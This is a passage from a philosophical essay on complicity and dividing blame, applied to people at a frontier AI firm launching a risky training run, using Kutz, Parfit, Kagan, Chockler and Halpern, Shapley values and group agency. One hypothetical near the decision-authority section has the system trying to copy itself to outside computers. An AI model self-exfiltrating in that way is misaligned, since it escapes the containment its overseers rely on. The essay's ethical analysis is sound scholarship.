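Kutz's Dresden example proves less than he thinks. He argues that because no airman made a difference to the death toll, no airman caused the deaths. But an act can be a cause without being necessary for the result. Suppose that 1,000 planes flew and that 900 was the fewest that could have started the firestorm. Each plane belongs to a group of 900 that would have been enough, but would have fallen short without that plane. This meets Porter and colleagues' test for a cause, so every crew helped to cause the firestorm. Each crew probably also affected how the fire spread and which buildings burned first, and these effects are far more relevant to the harm than the colour of a murderer's shirt is to a murder. Cases where nobody uses the help, such as Larkin's, support Kutz better.

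The engineers in the standing case are even less like the airmen. The run needs 60 engineers, so if exactly 60 work on it, none of them is redundant, even though one of the other 40 willing engineers could replace any of them. Those 40 contribute nothing unless someone drops out. Someone who believes that complicity must be causal can therefore count all 60 as contributors.

Kutz also needs an account of harms that people don't act together to produce. If two strangers happen to shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal, they have no shared project. If surplus causes are not causes, as the Dresden argument assumes, neither stranger caused the death either, so nobody is to blame for it, which can't be right.

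Lawson proposes widening the Complicity Principle to fix a related problem. In his example, climate change, each driver adds a negligible amount of carbon dioxide and nobody drives in order to warm the planet. Kutz's principle does not cover the drivers, since they are not taking part in a joint act of pollution. Under Lawson's version, I am complicit if I *knowingly contribute* to a harm that our actions produce together, whether or not we share a goal. He leaves the second half of the principle unchanged.

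The change could matter a great deal for AI, because rival firms do not intend to do anything together but each adds to the total risk. An engineer at one firm is complicit at most in what that firm does on Kutz's version, but could be complicit in the risk that the whole industry creates on Lawson's. Lawson insists, however, that people can be blameworthy even if their attempts to contribute have no causal effect. This is hard to understand once he no longer requires a shared goal. A would-be participant in a massacre who fails to kill anyone is still connected to the others by what they are all trying to do, but a driver whose car won't start has no connection to climate change.

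Pauer-Studer objects to how Kutz handles excuses. Accused people tend to pick a flattering description of what they did, and Kutz answers that Miriam's description of her job is not psychologically sustainable. Pauer-Studer thinks this underestimates people's capacity for self-deception, since someone might sincerely believe for an entire career that they only worked in the lab.

She proposes looking instead at the rules and aims that define a person's professional role. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but one who rejects the rules that make up the game is not. Similarly, a person's professional identity depends on the principles of the institution that provides the job. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. She argues that when such a person describes their work as harmless, or even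 morally proper, the description can be incoherent given the institution the work belongs to.

On this view, a safety researcher's job title would do very little to determine whether she is complicit. If the firm's rules allow her findings to stop a training run, she can coherently say that her job is to prevent harm. That claim is harder to make coherently, however sincerely she believes it, if the firm conducts the tests only so that it can announce them.

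*Complicity and the responsibility dilemma* (Jensen 2018) is the most direct attack on complicity without causation. It is about which people may be killed in war to stop an unjust threat. The philosopher Saba Bazargan had earlier used Kutz's idea to explain why soldiers on the unjust side can be legitimate targets even if they contribute no more to the threat than many civilians do. Bazargan imagines a lookout who falls asleep during a bank robbery in which the robbers kill two witnesses. The robbery would have gone ahead without a lookout, but she still seems to bear some liability for the deaths.

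Jensen thinks this is because we assume she had some effect. The other robbers were probably bolder because they believed somebody was keeping watch. He therefore changes the story so that everyone, including the lookout, knows in advance that she will be asleep, and her presence encourages no one. It is then hard to believe that anyone could kill her for her part in the robbery. If she still seems guilty of something, Jensen suggests, it is failing to call the police.

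Jensen treats a firing squad in the same way. Five people shoot at an innocent prisoner, and one of them has been given a practice round by mistake. That shooter seems as guilty as the others, but she reasonably expected her rifle to fire, so she helped to create the threat. Jensen expects that most people would judge her very differently if she had known it would not fire. He concludes that an intention to take part is seriously incriminating only if the person is also causally responsible for a harm or a threat, or for failing to prevent one.

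Jensen's revised robbery case is convincing, but it concerns whether someone may be killed, which takes much more to justify than criticism does. A person who joins a robbery knowing that she will be useless might deserve some contempt even if nobody may shoot her, and Jensen allows that mild disapproval of people who merely express support for a wrong may be appropriate. His view also counts more people as complicit in the standing case than one might expect, because the wrong there is exposing people to a risk, and he accepts that causing a threat is enough. An engineer whose work helps the run go ahead has contributed to the threat, whether or not the run ends in catastrophe.

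Two other critics, Margaret Gilbert and Tracy Isaacs, object that Kutz gives every participant the same connection to the same wrong. This seems to make each Dresden airman answerable for the bombing of the entire city and a junior clerk as responsible as the chief executive. Lawson replies that some jobs commit a person to the group's goal more than others. The vice-president who sells mines has to aim at selling them and track how well they sell, while the shipping clerk only has to get the packages out in good order. Lawson looks first at how closely the role is connected to the wrong, and only then at how much the person caused within that role.

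### More than complicity, and less

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, divide people more finely than into principals, the complicit and everyone else. Those who literally cooperate in a wrong are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility, shared with the others, for its outcome. Contributors make a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits, and only they are complicit in the strict sense. Other people are associated with a wrong but contribute nothing to it. An official who pardons an already completed crime may be an example.

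Lepora and Goodin count a contribution as complicity if it is causal "or potentially causal". They therefore agree with Gardner on most cases, but are closer to Kutz's later view on help that goes unused. They also grade contributions, for instance by how close they are to the wrong and whether the contributor can reverse them.

Lepora and Goodin require that contributors know, or should have known, what they are contributing to. Contributors need not share the principal's purpose, although sharing it makes them more to blame. Suppose a stranger buys rope from a shopkeeper, planning to strangle someone with it. If she has no idea of his plan, she has no reason to refuse. If he tells her his plan, she has every reason to refuse, and if she sells him the rope for the money, her lack of interest in the murder is no defence. Requiring a shared purpose would excuse her and other contributors who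 are indifferent to the victims.

According to Kutz, British law generally requires only that an accomplice knew their act would tend to help the crime, while the dominant American rule requires that they intended to help it. If the American rule required intent to create the risk itself, it would excuse most people in a frontier AI firm, since none of them is trying to expose anyone to danger. But they do intend to build the model, and most of them can find out that building it is dangerous.

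### Five people on four accounts

The following verdicts apply these philosophers' views to frontier AI firms, which none of them was writing about. The verdicts are based on the assumptions that the run is wrong, nobody is acting under duress, and all five people know about the risk. The shareholder bought a few shares from another investor and never votes. The academic published a training method three years ago, expecting that firms like this one would use it.

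| Person | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin | Lawson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities engineer | Complicit | Complicit, unless justified | Co-principal or close contributor | Complicit |
| Safety researcher | Complicit if testing is part of the run | Depends on what she changes and why | Contributor if her work helps the run go ahead | Complicit if her work adds to the risk |
| Payroll clerk | Complicit, at the edge | Contributes, but probably justified | Distant contributor | Minimally complicit |
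| Passive shareholder | Doubtful | Probably not complicit | Probably contributes nothing | Probably not complicit |
| Outside academic | Not complicit | Complicit, unless justified | Contributor | Complicit, to a low degree |

The engineer is the easiest to classify, since he or she both takes part and contributes. But it is unclear whether "complicit" is too weak a word. If the wrong is the chief executive's decision, the engineer contributes to somebody else's wrong. If the wrong is carrying out the training run, the engineer is one of the people who do it, and so a co-principal on Lepora and Goodin's account. "Co-principal" seems more accurate for an engineer who starts the run, and "complicit" for one who wrote a small tool for it months earlier.

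The accounts lead to different conclusions if the firm discards an engineer's code before the run begins. Kutz would still hold the engineer complicit, since the engineer did the work as part of the project. Gardner would call this a failed attempt to help, unless the work had some other effect, such as showing colleagues what to avoid. Lepora and Goodin could count the code as a potential contribution.

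A safety researcher who opposes the run may still be complicit if she tests the model so that the firm can proceed. Kutz did not think that Miriam's pacifism excused her, and the researcher is in much the same position. Gardner's view is more favourable to her, because he thinks we may need to ask whether a person's contribution was justified before we call them an accomplice. If she took the job to reduce the risk, and had good reason to think that she would, she may not be complicit. A colleague who did identical work for the salary could not use that defence.

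A causal test can count many parties as complicit, including the payroll clerk. The engineers would leave if nobody paid them, so the clerk contributes to the training run, as do the cleaners and the local power company. Kutz's test is a little narrower because it excludes the power company, which is not trying to do its part in the firm's project. Lawson would add that someone can be implicated in a wrong without being blameworthy, all things considered. He thinks a shipping clerk with a family to support and few other job options is almost certainly justified in staying, because such a remote contribution takes little to justify. A payroll clerk in the same circumstances could make the same argument.

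Levine's view of shareholders is stricter than any verdict in the table. He thinks that if he chooses to buy stock in a company whose negligence kills people, it is his moral problem, even if he had no reason to know about the negligence. This view is hard to derive from participatory intentions, since a person can buy shares for retirement without meaning to do any part of what the firm does. Causation doesn't easily support it either when the money goes to the previous owner of the shares. An investor who buys new shares to pay for the run would be complicit on all four accounts.

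The accounts disagree most about the academic. She has no part in the firm's project, so she is not complicit on Kutz's test, even if her method makes the run possible. The payroll clerk is complicit on the same test, despite being able to leave tomorrow without anyone noticing. Gardner would reverse this ranking if the academic has no adequate justification for publishing. That seems closer to the truth if she expected a firm to use the method for a reckless run. But a published method also reaches hospitals, other laboratories and possibly people working on safeguards, so she may well have had an adequate justification. An engineer who developed the same method inside the firm, specifically for this run, could not use those other benefits as a justification.

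## How much one contributor among many contributes

An engineer can accept being complicit in the training run and still ask how much of it is their doing. In the standing case, the run needs 60 engineers and 100 are willing, so it would go ahead if any one of them refused. This is overdetermination, meaning that people make more contributions than the outcome needs. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) sets out the defence this offers, the inefficacy argument, which holds that if an act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from that act.

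To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all 100 engineers have agreed to work on the run, and count each agreement as a contribution.

### Parfit's torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the best-known reply to the inefficacy argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts just as wrongly as under the old method.

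One explanation is that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, so each torturer adds a tiny amount of suffering to each of a thousand victims. Parfit believes this is possible but prefers not to rely on it, because of a variation in which only one torturer turns up for work and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses the button once, knowing that nobody will feel the difference. Parfit is inclined to think he acts wrongly, but many people disagree. Those who disagree can still condemn the thousand torturers if the wrong lies in what the torturers do together.

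Parfit claims that an act that harms no one may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. This explains why two people who fire fatal shots at the same victim at the same moment both act wrongly, even though neither shot made a difference.

Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the harm, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

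In the standing case, the smallest group that could have prevented the run is the chief executive alone, so this rule, read literally, has the strange result of leaving out all 100 engineers. Setting the chief executive aside doesn't help much, because any 41 engineers could have stopped the run, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit saw a similar problem in a rescue where five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners, though the weight of four would have been enough.

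For cases like the platform, Parfit's rule depends on what people believe. Someone who thinks that a group doing good already has enough members has no moral reason to join it. Parfit states this rule only for benefits, and it can't carry over to harms unchanged. An engineer therefore can't simply use it to argue that nobody has a reason to stay out of a harmful group that is already large enough. By that argument, Y could shoot with a clear conscience once he knew that X was going to.

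Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. The draft defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences. Anyone who agrees with him needs another explanation of why the two shooters acted wrongly, perhaps that each expected to kill.

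### The chance of tipping the balance

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives an explanation that doesn't rely on groups. His main example is buying a chicken from a supermarket whose butcher orders another 25 whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but a buyer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected harm is therefore one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement for every bird sold. Kagan assumes that this suffering outweighs the buyer's enjoyment of eating the chicken.

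Kagan considers a shop that orders more chickens each time 25 are sold. He points out that a buyer makes a difference only if the total sold is an exact multiple of 25, regardless of the buyer's place in the queue. If exactly 25 people buy chickens, any of them could have prevented the order by not buying. If 67 people do, none of them could have changed the number of orders, including the person who bought the 50th.

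The same reasoning applies to an engineer deciding whether to join the run. Joining makes a difference only if exactly 59 of the other 99 join. If the catastrophe is extinction, the engineer is answerable for the run's 160 million expected deaths multiplied by the chance that exactly 59 others join.

| What the engineer believes about the other 99 | Chance of being decisive | Expected deaths from joining |
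|---|---|---|
| Every number of joiners from 0 to 99 is equally likely | 1% | 1.6 million |
| Each joins with a 60% chance, independently | About 8% | About 13 million |
| Each joins with a 90% chance, independently | Less than 1 in 500 trillion | Less than a millionth of one death |
| All 99 will certainly join | 0 | 0 |

So Kagan's reply is powerful when the outcome is in doubt but almost useless otherwise. This is hard to see in his chicken example, because the butcher's threshold recurs every 25 sales and a buyer rarely knows how close the next one is. The training run has only one threshold. The third row is probably too reassuring, though, since engineers at the same firm talk to one another and read the same news. If one has doubts, others probably do too, which makes a wave of refusals far more likely than the assumption of independence implies.

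Kagan accepts what the last row implies. He imagines learning from a reliable source that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. A 67th purchase can't cause an order, so a consequentialist has no objection to it, apart from side effects such as encouraging others. An engineer who knew that the other 99 had irrevocably agreed would be in the same position.

Few engineers know anything so definite, and Parfit warns against treating small chances as zero. He writes that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but it is not irrational for a nuclear engineer to worry about the same chance of killing a million. The warning also applies to the quality of an engineer's work, which the table leaves out. Careless work that raised the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 8,000 expected deaths, even if the run was certain to go ahead.

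Kagan also denies that there can be cases like the Harmless Torturers, in which no single act makes any difference to how the victim feels. If asked "are you in pain?", the victim would say no with none of the thousand switches on and yes with all of them on. Kagan argues that the answer must change somewhere in between, if only from a confident no to a hesitant one, and that the switch that changes it makes a difference the victim can feel. This argument matters less for the run than for the torturers, because a run either happens or doesn't.

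### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, who published a reply to Kagan in 2011, thinks someone can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. She doesn't think a person's reason to act has to depend on the chance of being decisive. Her *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* discusses everyday choices, such as what to buy, where enough people choosing differently would reduce a serious harm but no single choice seems to matter.

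The contribution must not be superfluous. Roughly, when the person acts, it must still be possible that too few people will do their part to bring about the outcome. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for a thousand wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, perhaps too little for him to notice. On Nefsky's view, someone who adds a pint while the cart is filling can help to relieve the men's thirst, but someone who adds one when the cart is already full can't, because the water overflows.

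An engineer who joins a training run when 30 others have signed up helps it happen, even if 69 more join the next day. One who joins after 99 others seems superfluous. But engineers can resign, so the last to join can also help it happen, as long as the run might still fail for lack of staff. By the same reasoning, an engineer who refuses can help stop the run if 40 others might still refuse.

Nefsky and Kagan disagree most in the third row of the table. Kagan gives almost no weight to a chance of less than one in 500 trillion, but the outcome is still possible, so Nefsky can say that refusing might help. That possibility may not be enough to require anyone to refuse. Walsh, writing about collective harm, accepts that individuals can make a non-superfluous contribution to change but denies that this gives them an obligation, and places the responsibility on the collective instead. Walsh's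 objection is strongest when success is only barely possible and the engineer would lose their job by refusing, and much weaker if 35 colleagues have already refused.

Nefsky's test covers whether a contribution can help but not how much it helps, so it does not measure how much more the chief executive contributes than an engineer.

### The NESS test

The NESS test, from legal theory, determines who counts as a contributor before anyone measures how much they contributed. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, attributes the test to the legal scholar Richard Wright. Porter and colleagues define a cause in essentially the same way, requiring that an act belong to some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome only with that act included.

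The chief executive's approval, one engineer's agreement and the agreement of any 59 others are together enough for the run. Without that engineer, only 59 agree, which is too few. The engineer is therefore a cause of the run under this test, and by the same reasoning so is each of the other 99. The chief executive is also a cause, because no number of engineers is enough without approval. Someone uninvolved is not a cause, because removing them from any sufficient set leaves it sufficient.

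The NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set) handles this case better than Parfit's smallest-group test. Under NESS, a person contributes if they were needed in any set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, so the engineers still count as contributors even though the chief executive could have stopped the run alone.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees build a theory of moral responsibility on the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test of causation. A person is responsible for an outcome if they chose their act autonomously, the act was a NESS cause of the outcome, and they had a way to avoid being such a cause. The version published in 2012 calls the last condition "avoidance potential". This condition makes precise the idea that we can blame people only if we could reasonably have demanded that they act otherwise.

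The avoidance condition compares a person's options by how likely each is to make them a cause of the outcome. An engineer who refuses to work on the run has no chance of being one of its causes, even though the run remains almost as likely. So "it would have happened anyway" is not a defence. Braham and van Hees use their theory to argue that Thompson is too quick to conclude that many hands make it hard to hold individuals responsible, and that the philosopher Philip Pettit is too quick to conclude that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is.

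On this theory, each engineer who freely chose to join is responsible for the run, and so is the chief executive. The test does not distinguish between them because it determines only whether someone is responsible, not how responsible they are.

### How far a person is from being decisive

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, treat causation as a matter of degree. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each voter is a cause of the victory but seems less responsible for it than if the result had been 6–5. Chockler and Halpern count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on one person's act. If that number is *k*, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). Someone who was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0.

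In a 6–5 vote, each of the winner's voters is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before a given voter became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

The calculation for the standing case is just as short:

1. The chief executive can stop the run without anyone else changing their mind. *k* is 0, and the degree is 1/(0 + 1) = 1.
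2. An engineer can stop it only if exactly 60 are taking part, including that engineer. All 100 have agreed, so 40 others would have to refuse first. *k* is 40, and the degree is 1/(40 + 1) = 1/41, or about 0.024.

No smaller set of changes would make the engineer's choice decisive. Changing the chief executive's mind would stop the run whatever the engineer did.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites research finding that this measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. The measure therefore describes a common intuition fairly well, though that intuition could be wrong.

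Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they believe. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one of them, nobody knows which, has live bullets, that one has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10 if they think the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles. An engineer who thinks it equally likely that all 100 have agreed or that only the necessary 60 have would have a degree of blame for the run of about 0.51, the average of 1/41 and 1.

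The results also depend on how detailed the description is. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the description includes only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy is not a cause and Suzy's degree is 1, unless we exclude the possibility that Billy throws and misses, in which case it is again 1/2. A description of the run that recorded which 60 engineers did the work would raise the same difficulty. Each of the 60 has a degree of 1 if we may imagine the 40 in reserve staying idle, and 1/41 if we may not.

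### Dividing blame by the Shapley value

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern 2019) assigns blame to a group first, then divides it among the members. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each correctly expects that at least 10 others will, so each overfishes too. An earlier definition, by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, blames people for the difference they believed they could make, reduced by what they would have had to give up to make it. By that definition, each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to zero, even though the group is clearly to blame.

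Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the fishermen could have achieved by coordinating. A group's blameworthiness is the largest reduction it could have made in the probability of the bad outcome, multiplied by a factor that shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the burden of doing so rises. The group is hardly to blame if no two fishermen speak the same language, because coordinating would be a heavy burden, but it is very much to blame if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

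They then divide the whole group's blame among its members under three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total. Swapping members' names must not change the share each person gets. If someone adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one scenario as in another, their share in the first must be at least as large as in the second. The economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. It is the average amount a member adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join.

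When the standing case includes only the chief executive and the 100 engineers, the calculation does not require listing every order in which they could join the run. The first step considers causal power and leaves costs aside. The 101 people hypothetically join one at a time in random order, and whoever makes the run possible gets the credit.

1. The chief executive is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to 100 engineers ahead in the order. That makes 101 equally likely positions.
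2. The chief executive makes the run possible if at least 60 engineers have already joined. This is true of the positions with 60 to 100 engineers ahead, which is 41 of them.
3. The chief executive's value is therefore 41/101, or about 0.41.
4. The values add up to 1, so the engineers have 60/101 between them. They are interchangeable, so each has 60/10,100, or about 0.006.

Counting refusals instead of participation gives the same answer. If people refuse one at a time, the run stops as soon as the chief executive or the 41st engineer refuses, so the chief executive's refusal is decisive in 41 of the 101 possible positions in the order.

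Changing the number of engineers the run needs changes both measures.

| Engineers needed, out of 100 | Degree of responsibility: chief executive | Degree of responsibility: each engineer | Shapley value: chief executive | Shapley value: each engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.802 | 0.0020 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.406 | 0.0059 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.109 | 0.0089 |
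| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

If the run needs all 100 engineers, everyone has a veto, and both measures assign each engineer as much power as the chief executive. If it needs only one, each engineer has almost no power, because stopping it would require all 100 to refuse.

The Shapley values measure blame only once the costs are put back in. Without costs, and with the run itself as the bad outcome, any group that could have stopped the run has a blameworthiness of 1, so blame matches causal power exactly. If the bad outcome is instead the catastrophe, stopping the run would have lowered the catastrophe's probability by only 0.02, so the chief executive's blameworthiness is about 0.008 and each engineer's about 0.0001.

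But organising 41 refusals is harder than refusing alone. Suppose this difficulty halves the blameworthiness of any group made up only of engineers, while the chief executive can still stop the run without difficulty. The chief executive's share of the blame for the run then rises from 0.41 to about 0.70, and each engineer's falls to about 0.003. If the engineers cannot coordinate at all, the chief executive bears all the blame. So a firm could reduce its engineers' blame on this measure by keeping them from talking to one another.

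Friedenberg and Halpern found that an individual's share of blame can also rise when coordination is harder. In their example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven and fails. One member who voted no believed that colleagues could win votes through social pressure. Given those beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers about 0.073. If she had thought the pressure less effective, the committee's would fall to 0.317 but hers would rise to 0.079, because her own vote would have mattered more. If changing her vote had required a quarter of the sacrifice, hers would rise to 0.120.

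### Why the measures disagree

The chief executive is 41 times as responsible for the run as an engineer on Chockler and Halpern's measure, and about 68 times as responsible on the Shapley value. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains why such differences arise. Chockler and Halpern's measure depends only on the smallest group through which a person could have changed the outcome, while the Shapley value takes into account every group to which the person could have made a difference.

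In the paper's example, two pairs of people could have changed the outcome, persons 1 and 3 or persons 2 and 3. Each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2 because the smallest group in which they could have changed the outcome has two members. Person 3's Shapley value is two thirds and the others' are one sixth each, because no group can change the outcome without person 3. In the standing case, the chief executive can similarly stop the run alone, and so makes a difference to any group of engineers too small to stop it themselves. An engineer makes a difference only to a group that has exactly 40 other engineers and not the chief executive.

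The measures also serve different purposes. Degrees of responsibility are meant to be comparable across situations, so adding more responsible people need not lower anyone else's. The Shapley value compares people within one situation by dividing a fixed amount among them, though whether blame comes in a fixed amount is disputed. Suppose a chip supplier could also have stopped the run by withholding its computers. The chief executive's degree of responsibility stays at 1 and each engineer's at 1/41. The chief executive's Shapley value falls from 0.41 to about 0.32 and each engineer's from 0.0059 to about 0.0036, although none of them has done anything differently. The degree of responsibility seems to be the more accurate measure of blame here, because it is hard to see why a supplier's veto should make the chief executive's approval less serious.

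The Shapley value is also a poor guide to what anyone should do. In one of Parfit's cases, four people are about to save a hundred miners, and a fifth person could either join them or save ten other people alone. The Shapley value credits each of five rescuers with 20 lives, which makes joining look twice as good as saving the ten. But the four would save all the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins them, the ten die and no additional miners are saved. Kagan objects to dividing up results in this way because a person's share of what a group does does not measure what their own act changed. An engineer deciding whether to join the run should therefore not treat 0.006 as the size of their effect.

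Neither calculation distinguishes one engineer from another. The person who designed the training method and the person who fixed a minor bug each get 1/41 in one and 0.006 in the other, because the standing case counts only how many people agreed. A model could give the designer a veto if the run couldn't happen without the design, but someone would have to know the design was essential before doing the calculation.

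The score also ignores motives, so an engineer who hoped the run would fail gets the same score as one who didn't care whom it killed. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. Their example is Harry Truman, who was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether he acted reprehensibly also requires asking what else he could have done. Friedenberg and Halpern do include alternatives and their costs, but they leave open whose beliefs to use. An engineer who had never heard of the 2% estimate would be blameless for the catastrophe if judged by their own beliefs, but someone who thinks they should have asked would still blame them.

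## Decision authority: executives, boards and those who carry out the plan

In the standing case, a technician could stop the run alone by cutting power to the data centre. Chockler and Halpern's measure would therefore give the technician a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as the chief executive. Few people would blame the two equally, because cutting the power would be sabotage, while deciding about the run is the chief executive's job. The chief executive's decision has authority, meaning that colleagues treat it as settling what they should do next.

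### Starting, stopping and setting the terms

Only the chief executive can start the run, but several others can stop it. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and 41 engineers can refuse to work. The chief executive needs a good reason to start the run, because it would not happen without that decision. Someone who fails to stop it has more possible excuses. A director may have heard about the run too late, or may have had no way to prevent it short of dismissing the chief executive, which can be difficult even when the board has the formal power to do so. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week.

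A board can give up most of these excuses by requiring its own approval for every training run above a certain size. The directors then share the power to start these runs, and their silence no longer allows one to go ahead. Directors who reject such a rule have chosen not to be asked about every large run.

Setting the terms on which other people work is a less visible power. It includes deciding who reads the risk estimate, how long the tests last, whether a bad result delays the run and what happens to people who object. These decisions change what others know and control, and therefore how much blame they can bear. On Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, engineers who cannot coordinate bear none of the blame for the run. If they cannot coordinate because the chief executive forbade them to discuss the run, the chief executive is to blame for both the ban and the run.

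The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. It had sailed with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin. But the official inquiry found that captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and that managers had dismissed the request, leaving a system in which one crewman's mistake could sink the ship.

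Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) find in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations often knew about the dangers before a disaster and failed to act on them. For example, business pressure led Boeing to suppress much of the safety work on a new subsystem for its 737 MAX 8. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

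Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from future AI, so they would probably object to the standing case, but their argument about organisations doesn't depend on the size of the harm. They think that many current approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers or consumers. An executive who gives engineers a safety checklist and a fixed launch date does something similar.

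### Making the plan and carrying it out

The court that tried the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem in 1961 held that responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who uses the weapon. The crimes in that case are not comparable to a training run, but the reasoning applies to large organisations generally. Planners choose among many options, while the people who carry out a plan often choose only whether to take part. The chief executive in the standing case could have approved a smaller run, ordered longer tests or waited a year, none of which an engineer could do. A planner's bad decision also affects the work of everyone who carries out the plan.

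Making a plan usually attracts more blame than carrying it out, because the planner usually makes more of the choices. The exception is a planner who chooses very little. An analyst who schedules a training run on the chief executive's instructions has literally made a plan, but is less to blame than the person who decided that the run would happen.

Someone carrying out a plan may also have a lot of discretion. Suppose the chief executive tells the safety researcher to test the system for as long as necessary, and she stops after a day because she wants to go on holiday. She carried out a reasonable plan unreasonably. Or suppose an engineer monitoring the run sees the system trying to copy itself to outside computers and has the authority to stop the run, but lets it continue. The engineer knows more than the chief executive did when approving the run, and may well be more to blame for what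 happens next.

Neither case does much to clear the chief executive if the plan was reckless from the start, because one person's blame doesn't reduce another's.

### Whether the firm itself is to blame

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organisations are group agents, which form judgements and act on them through their own procedures, and can be to blame in their own right. He sets three conditions for this. The organisation must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and be guided by those judgements. It must have reasonable access to the information it needs. It must also have enough freedom and control to make the choice.

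One objection is that "the firm wanted to launch" is just shorthand for what most of its members wanted, a view the philosopher Anthony Quinton held of groups in general. List replies that social scientists cannot explain how firms and states behave without attributing goals and beliefs to them, which is some reason to think the goals and beliefs are real. But List's definition of an agent with goals and beliefs is loose enough to include a thermostat, which nobody blames because it cannot judge whether its choices are right. List's case for blaming firms depends on whether they can make that judgment.

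He also rejects the popular inference that when the blame individuals deserve seems too small for a disaster, the firm must deserve the rest. If crowds meet unforeseeably in a town centre and their meeting causes a stampede, but nobody did anything wrong, there is no blame to assign.

The firm in the standing case seems to meet all three conditions. It employs people to assess safety, has a written estimate of the risk and can decline to go ahead. The first condition would be in doubt if no safety assessment had ever been able to delay a run, because the firm would then be making judgements without being guided by them. Oddly, this means a firm could escape blame by having worse procedures. List suggests that governments should license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if those organisations can show they are fit to be held responsible. He says that if the ferry company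 fell short of that standard, it should never have been allowed to run ferries.

### A committee that launches a run most of it opposes

A firm can reach a conclusion that most of the people deciding for it reject. Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It goes back to an example about courts that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager published in 1986.

Suppose the chief executive hands the decision about the run to a launch committee of three. Under the firm's rule, the run may go ahead if and only if both the safety tests and the containment (the barriers that stop the system from acting outside the firm's own computers) are adequate. Member A trusts the tests but not the containment, B trusts the containment but not the tests, and C trusts both.

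| Member | Are the tests adequate? | Is the containment adequate? | Should the run launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee can reach opposite decisions depending on how it votes, without anyone lying or making a logical error. Members reject the launch by two votes to one if they vote on it directly. If they instead vote on each requirement and apply the firm's rule to the results, both requirements pass by two votes to one and the run launches.

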